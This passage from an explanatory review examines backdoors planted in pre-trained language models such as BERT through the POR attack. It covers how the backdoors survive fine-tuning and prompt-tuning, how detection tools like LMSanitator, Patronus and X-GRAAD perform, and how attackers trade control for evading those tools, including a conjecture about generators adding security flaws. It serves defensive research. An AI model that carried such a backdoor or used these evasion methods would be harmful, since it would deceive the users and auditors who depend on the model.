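| Yahoo topics | 126,000 | 66.9% | 36.7% | – | – |
| DBpedia | 504,000 | 53.8% | 65.8% | – | – |
| Yelp | 585,000 | 99.6% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 95.4% |

Dataset size alone does not determine how well the backdoor survives. It survived in both repetitions on Yelp, which has more training examples than the largest Amazon sample. On Enron, which has a twentieth of DBpedia's data, it did worse than on Yelp in every column. These figures do not disprove the Amazon result, because the triggers, the number of labels and the measure all differ, and none of the three teams varied dataset size on several tasks.

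Task difficulty may better predict how well the backdoor survives. In the 2023 results, POR-1 had its three lowest success rates on Enron, Ling-Spam and DBpedia, the only three of 11 tasks on which a clean model was about 99% accurate. Strong evidence for the right label may be harder for a trigger to override. This pattern comes from one set of results, and the 2025 figures for Ling-Spam don't fit it.

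Both sets of figures are independent of the original paper, but Wei Du, Haodong Zhao and Gongshen Liu worked on both. Even so, the figures differ by 45 percentage points for POR-1 on Ling-Spam. The teams used different trigger words and different numbers of them, and the 2021 results had already shown how much single triggers vary. The number of copies in each test text also matters. Du and colleagues inserted three copies of a trigger into each text when they planted the backdoor. If they also used three copies in testing, a success rate near 50% on spam would be about right for triggers that need five or six copies on average.

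A success rate should also be compared with a baseline, because classifiers make mistakes even without a backdoor. For clean BERT models, Zhao and colleagues measured rates of 0.4% on Enron and 12.1% on Yelp, so even the weak Enron result is a real effect. On a dataset of hateful posts, however, Du and colleagues measured 76.4% for a clean model, probably because it already missed most of the hateful posts. That high baseline makes POR-1's 100% on the same dataset less impressive.

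The backdoor did not reduce accuracy much. On the 11 tasks in the 2023 tests, the POR-1 model was at most 0.35 points less accurate than the clean one, and on some tasks it was more accurate.

Zhao and colleagues also tried two models from outside the BERT generation. In classifiers built on GPT-Neo, a text-generating model with 1.3 billion weights, POR-1 succeeded on 93.9% to 98.8% of texts in three tasks and on 42.5% of Enron emails. In classifiers built on bge-large-en-v1.5, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search, POR-1's success rate over ten tasks ranged from 79.1%, again on Enron, to 100%.

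### When the user trains only a prompt

Some users leave the downloaded weights unchanged and use prompt-tuning, which trains a small set of extra numbers that the model processes along with the text. In one version, these amount to about 0.01% of the weights that fine-tuning would change. The method is attractive because a company can use one large model for many tasks, but a backdoor in that model then reaches all of them.

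Wei and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompt-tuning on AG News, using a RoBERTa model with a POR backdoor. As they added training data, the attack success rate fell for the fine-tuned model but stayed high for the prompt-tuned one. With 6,000 examples, the prompt-tuned model's outputs for texts with a trigger were still close to the planted vector, while the fine-tuned model's outputs had moved far from it. This is expected because prompt-tuning does not change the weights that contain the backdoor. Their success rates are not comparable with the others here, because they try every trigger in turn and count a success if any of them causes a mistake.

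Du and colleagues found the same tendency in BERT, though less consistently. Using prompt-tuning instead of fine-tuning raised the average success rate of POR-1 triggers from 48.8% to 73.2% on Enron and from 53.8% to 87.4% on DBpedia, but lowered it from 99.6% to 90.8% on Yelp. Freezing the weights preserves the link between the trigger and its planted output, but the prompt and the head still affect which label the model predicts.

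Training only a prompt also made the backdoor easier to notice. With this method, the POR-1 model was 50.2% accurate on ordinary Yelp reviews, against 56.5% for a clean BERT. On film reviews with five ratings, the gap was more than eight points. Full fine-tuning left no such gap on either task, presumably because it repaired whatever damage the attacker's training had done to the model's ordinary outputs.

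## Detecting and removing the backdoor, and the evidence from newer models

Shen and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot effectively detect their backdoor. They report measurements for only one defence, fine-pruning, which tries to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. The idea is that a backdoor relies on neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary text, so deleting the least active neurons should remove it. Most triggers worked as well as before until 30% of the neurons were deleted, and by then clean accuracy had fallen from 98.35% to 89.45%. With 50% deleted, clean accuracy was down to 65% and two triggers still worked.

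This test may understate how well fine-pruning works. The full method retrains the model after pruning to recover its accuracy, while Shen and colleagues describe only the pruning. Zhao and colleagues did both steps on BERT models with a POR-1 backdoor, and fine-pruning worked better than in the 2021 test, but not reliably. The attack success rate fell from 98.5% to 3.4% on Ling-Spam and from 100% to 48.0% on SST-2 film reviews, where accuracy dropped by less than a point. On a set of abusive tweets, the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time.

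Shen and colleagues mostly argued against the other defences without testing them:

- **STRIP** replaces random words and treats a text as suspicious if its label never changes. They found that clean texts can keep their labels too, but gave no figures.
- **Neural Cleanse** reconstructs a trigger by adjusting an input little by little. They argued that this does not carry over directly to text, because there is nothing halfway between two words.
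- **ABS** looks for single neurons with unusual power over the output. They argued that no single neuron matters much in their attack.

A later experiment supports the argument about Neural Cleanse. Wei and colleagues ran PICCOLO, a trigger-search tool designed for text, 20 times on each of 12 models with POR backdoors, and it never found a real trigger. They had to leave out one step that works only if the backdoor is in the classification head, so they did not test the complete tool.

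### Searching for the abnormal output

The attack works because the model passes nearly the same output to the classification head for every text that contains a given trigger. In a clean model, no single word has this effect on texts as different as a film review and a news report. A defender can search for these matching outputs without knowing the trigger, the downstream task or the labels.

LMSanitator, the tool that Wei and colleagues built, looks for the output and not for the trigger. It inserts a few artificial word embeddings at a random place in clean sentences. These are lists of numbers that need not match any real word, so the tool can adjust them gradually, which it could not do with words. Write $p$ for the inserted numbers and $F$ for the model's output. Leaving aside a term that steers the search away from outputs it has already found, the tool minimises

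$$L = -\lambda_D \, \text{MSE}(F(x \oplus p), F(x)) + \lambda_{div} \, L_{div}.$$

The first term rewards an output that is far from the sentence's normal output. The second, $L_{div}$, is low when different sentences give similar outputs. The two weights $\lambda$ balance these terms. A filter then rejects any result whose inserted numbers lie outside the range of real words, or whose outputs still differ too much between sentences. If anything remains, the tool reports a backdoor.

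Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on 480 clean and 480 backdoored models, and it classified 92.8% of them correctly. It missed two of the 120 models with a POR backdoor on [CLS] and 18 of the 120 with a NeuBA backdoor. It found 11 of the 12 abnormal outputs in the two backdoored models that the NeuBA team published on Hugging Face.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the overall accuracy suggests. In the [CLS] tests, the tool flagged 24 of 240 clean models. If 10 of every 1,000 models on a repository had a POR backdoor, then at these rates the tool would flag about 10 backdoored models and 99 clean ones. An alarm would be a good reason to choose another model, but weak evidence against the publisher.

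LMSanitator can also protect a classifier in use. It compares the signs of the numbers in each output with those in the abnormal outputs it has recorded. If at least about 80% match, it removes words from the text until the match disappears. This reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in 40 of 72 tests. These are best-case figures, because the search found 239 of 252 planted outputs and the researchers gave LMSanitator any it had missed.

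This monitoring works better with prompt-tuning than with fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can move the model's outputs away from the recorded ones. A user who plans to fine-tune can still search the downloaded model first and reject it if the search finds a backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger and retraining the model

Fine-tuning does not change the trigger words, so Zhao and colleagues built Patronus to search for them. It starts with eight candidate words and inserts each into clean texts. It then scores the candidates on how similar the outputs are for texts with the same candidate, and how far those outputs are from the outputs of clean texts and of texts with other candidates. Patronus uses gradients to estimate which replacement words would improve the score most, swaps them in and repeats.

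It then checks each candidate with two cosine similarities. Adding the word to a text must change the output a lot (similarity below 0.4), and different texts containing the word must give nearly the same output (above 0.9). In a clean BERT, the candidate "rhyme" scored 0.95 and 0.70, so it failed both tests. One real trigger in a backdoored BERT scored about 0 and 0.9999.

Patronus detected 435 of 436 backdoored models, missing only a DeBERTa model with NeuBA. Its detection rate was at least 98.3% for every model family. It raised no false alarms on 15 clean models, but that is a small sample. A tool that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten, as LMSanitator did in the [CLS] tests, would still raise no false alarms on 15 clean models about a fifth of the time.

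Finding every trigger was harder. After five rounds of searching, Patronus had found all the single-token POR-1 triggers but only 77% of those that were longer words. Zhao and colleagues report that LMSanitator found fewer, but they had rebuilt it to search through real words, which removes the gradual adjustment that Wei and colleagues considered its main advantage.

Once Patronus has a list of triggers, there are two ways to repair the model. In the first, the user adds the triggers to copies of the training texts, keeps the correct labels and fine-tunes on both versions. On SST-2, this cut the success rate of POR-1 from 100% to 7.67%, about the same as for a clean BERT (8.02%), so the trigger no longer had any measurable effect. Accuracy stayed at 92.1%.

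Part of the backdoor remained, though. When the researchers plotted the outputs, texts with triggers still formed their own clusters, but the classifier had learned to give those clusters the right labels.

The second repair changes the pre-trained model itself, before any fine-tuning:

$$L = \sum \text{MSE}(M(x \oplus t), M(x)) + \lambda \sum \text{MSE}(M(x), M_{\text{frozen}}(x)).$$

Here $M$ is the model under repair and $t$ is a trigger that Patronus has found. The first sum pulls the output for a text with a trigger back to the output for the same text without the trigger. The second keeps the outputs for clean texts close to those of a frozen copy. This is almost the attacker's procedure in reverse, and after the repair the separate clusters disappeared from the plots.

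The published figures for this repair against POR-1 look misprinted, since they include 98.7% accuracy on SST-2, where no other model reaches 93%. Against POR-2, the repair reduced the attack success rate on SST-2 from 99.6% to 9.0%. On abusive tweets, 45.6% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 30.9% for a clean model.

### What hiding from the search costs the attacker

An attacker who knows about these tools can try to make the backdoor less regular. Wei and colleagues tested this by training POR models to give more varied outputs for texts with the same trigger. In one such setting, LMSanitator detected only half the models. The trigger still caused a mistake in 78% of texts, but it produced the label associated with it in only 38%. Evading the search therefore meant losing much of the control needed for a targeted attack. An attacker who only wants to cause mistakes, such as a spammer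 facing a two-label filter, would lose less.

Planting fewer triggers also made the backdoor somewhat harder to detect. With a single one-word trigger, the detection rate was 77% for RoBERTa-large but at least 97% for the other three models.

Zhao and colleagues tried three ways to keep Patronus from detecting the backdoor. Only one, which made the outputs for different triggers more alike, left POR with a high success rate. Patronus still detected most of the triggers, and retraining brought the success rate close to that of a clean model on all four tasks they tested.

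### The disagreement over X-GRAAD

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) describes X-GRAAD, a defence that needs neither a long search nor retraining. It checks each text as it reaches the finished classifier. To score each token, it multiplies a measure of the attention the token receives from other tokens by a measure of how strongly the token affects the predicted label. If a text's highest score is above the 95th percentile for clean texts, X-GRAAD alters one or two characters in the suspicious word so that it no longer works as a trigger.

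The researchers tested X-GRAAD against BadPre, which damages a model's representations without giving them a fixed target. On SST-2, the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.3% of the time with X-GRAAD. Zhao and colleagues got a very different result when they used X-GRAAD against POR-1. The table shows the attack success rates they measured, including those for ONION, which removes words that make a text less natural, and the first of the two Patronus repairs.

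| Task | No defence | Pruning and retraining | ONION | X-GRAAD | Patronus | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100.0% | 48.0% | 61.2% | 89.6% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Abusive tweets (OLID) | 100.0% | 98.4% | 77.5% | 97.2% | 29.9% | 30.9% |
| Ling-Spam | 98.5% | 3.4% | 37.6% | 55.9% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Enron spam | 58.6% | 49.9% | 17.9% | 58.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| AG News | 78.0% | 64.1% | 29.7% | 89.6% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
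| Yelp | 80.1% | 62.1% | 26.4% | 69.3% | 8.5% | 12.1% |

Das and colleagues did not test POR, and Zhao and colleagues did not test BadPre, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. The number of triggers in each text may explain part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues inserted three copies when they planted the backdoor. If they did the same in testing, altering one copy would leave two that still worked. The examples that Das and colleagues print contain only one copy. X-GRAAD may also do worse when run by a team promoting a rival method. Running the original code against both attacks, with the same number of copies, would settle much of this.

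X-GRAAD was only partly effective even in some of its creators' tests. On AG News with a DeBERTa model, an ordinary backdoor that tied a trigger to a label still succeeded 48.5% of the time.

### What a defender needs

| Tool | Required material | Reported time | Triggers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSanitator | Weights, 2,000 clean sentences, a few backdoored models for setting thresholds | 6 to 44 minutes to detect a backdoor, 3 to 24 hours for a full search | Words and phrases of up to three words |
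| Patronus | Weights, clean general text, a 7,000-word dictionary | About an hour per model for a full search | Single tokens and single words |
| X-GRAAD | Weights, attention and gradients of the finished classifier, clean texts from the task | Under a minute for the SST-2 test | Mostly short, rare words |

None of this takes much computing for a company that already fine-tunes its own models. LMSanitator's times were measured on a single consumer graphics card. Repairing a BERT model with Patronus took three passes of about five and a half minutes each, though on a much more powerful data-centre card.

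The harder requirement is access to the model's weights, which all three tools need. In the spam-filter example, the cloud provider could run the tools because it downloads and fine-tunes the model, but the email service only pays to use the finished filter, so it would have to rely on the provider to run them.

The defender also has to guess what kind of trigger to look for. Patronus has one mode for single tokens and another for whole words. In tests with POR backdoors, each mode missed the triggers the other was designed to find, so a user has to run both. Neither mode searches for phrases, although Shen and colleagues had used book titles such as *Don Quixote* as triggers. LMSanitator is less restricted because it doesn't need to identify the trigger. It also worked well against triggers that were common words, while X-GRAAD is based on the assumption that an attacker will avoid such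 words.

### Beyond BERT-type classifiers

Shen and colleagues did not test text generation. Zhao and colleagues came a little closer by trying Patronus on GPT-Neo, a text-generating model. With the same two thresholds, its check for real triggers was 95.3% accurate on GPT-Neo. The first repair reduced POR-1's success rate from 98.8% to 2.9% on AG News and from 42.5% to 0.5% on Enron. On bge-large-en-v1.5, the model for search and similar uses, the same repair reduced the rate from 100% to 5.9% on SST-2.

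These results extend the evidence to newer and larger models, but not to a new use, because GPT-Neo was still tested on choosing labels rather than writing answers. GPT-Neo is also tiny by 2026 standards.

The prompt-tuning experiments by Wei and colleagues come slightly closer to text generation. In one version, the model fills a gap in a sentence instead of using a new classification head, and the user translates the chosen word into a label, so that "great" might mean five stars and "terrible" one. A related attack called BToP ties its triggers to the model's output at that gap. In 20 of 24 tests, at least one of its six triggers caused a mistake in more than 99% of texts. This shows that a backdoor can control a single word the model chooses from a short list, but not that it can control a long answer or a piece of code.

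The supply-chain argument partly applies to models that write text. Anyone who runs downloaded weights unchanged also runs whatever the publisher put in them, so a backdoor does not have to survive fine-tuning to work. Zhao and colleagues cite PoisonGPT as an example of this threat. The company Mithril Security altered this language model to spread false news and uploaded it to Hugging Face. That demonstration concerned false content, so it is little evidence of whether a hidden trigger would survive further training.

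The defences may carry over less well to text generators. LMSanitator and Patronus rely on nearly identical outputs for all texts with a trigger, which an attacker needs to control an unknown classifier. An attacker doesn't need this from a text generator, which could write a different answer to every request and still do what the attacker wants, for example by adding a security flaw to any program it writes. These answers would not necessarily have similar representations. In the tests on classifiers, more varied outputs made the backdoor harder to find but also harder to control. With a generator, the attacker might avoid that trade-off. This is an inference from how the tools work, and neither team tested it.

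### Poisoned weights and poisoned data

POR is a weight-poisoning attack, in which the attacker runs the training, chooses the loss and publishes the resulting model. In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker only gets harmful examples into the training set, and someone else trains the model, perhaps a reputable company unaware of the poisoning.

The POR results provide little evidence about how easily an attack through poisoned data would work, because someone who plants text on public websites cannot add the POR loss to another company's training.

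BadPre is closer to data poisoning because it corrupts the examples in an ordinary training task, but the attacker still controls the training. Das and colleagues reproduced it by continuing BERT's training on a corpus in which every example was poisoned. For two of their other attacks, they poisoned 10% and 50% of the examples. A person adding pages to the web would probably control a far smaller share of a large model's training text.

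Choosing a trustworthy publisher protects against a stranger's poisoned weights, but not against poisoned data that the publisher never noticed. Searching the model for a backdoor could help in both cases, but it could help with poisoned data only if that data produced the kind of regular output that the search tools look for.
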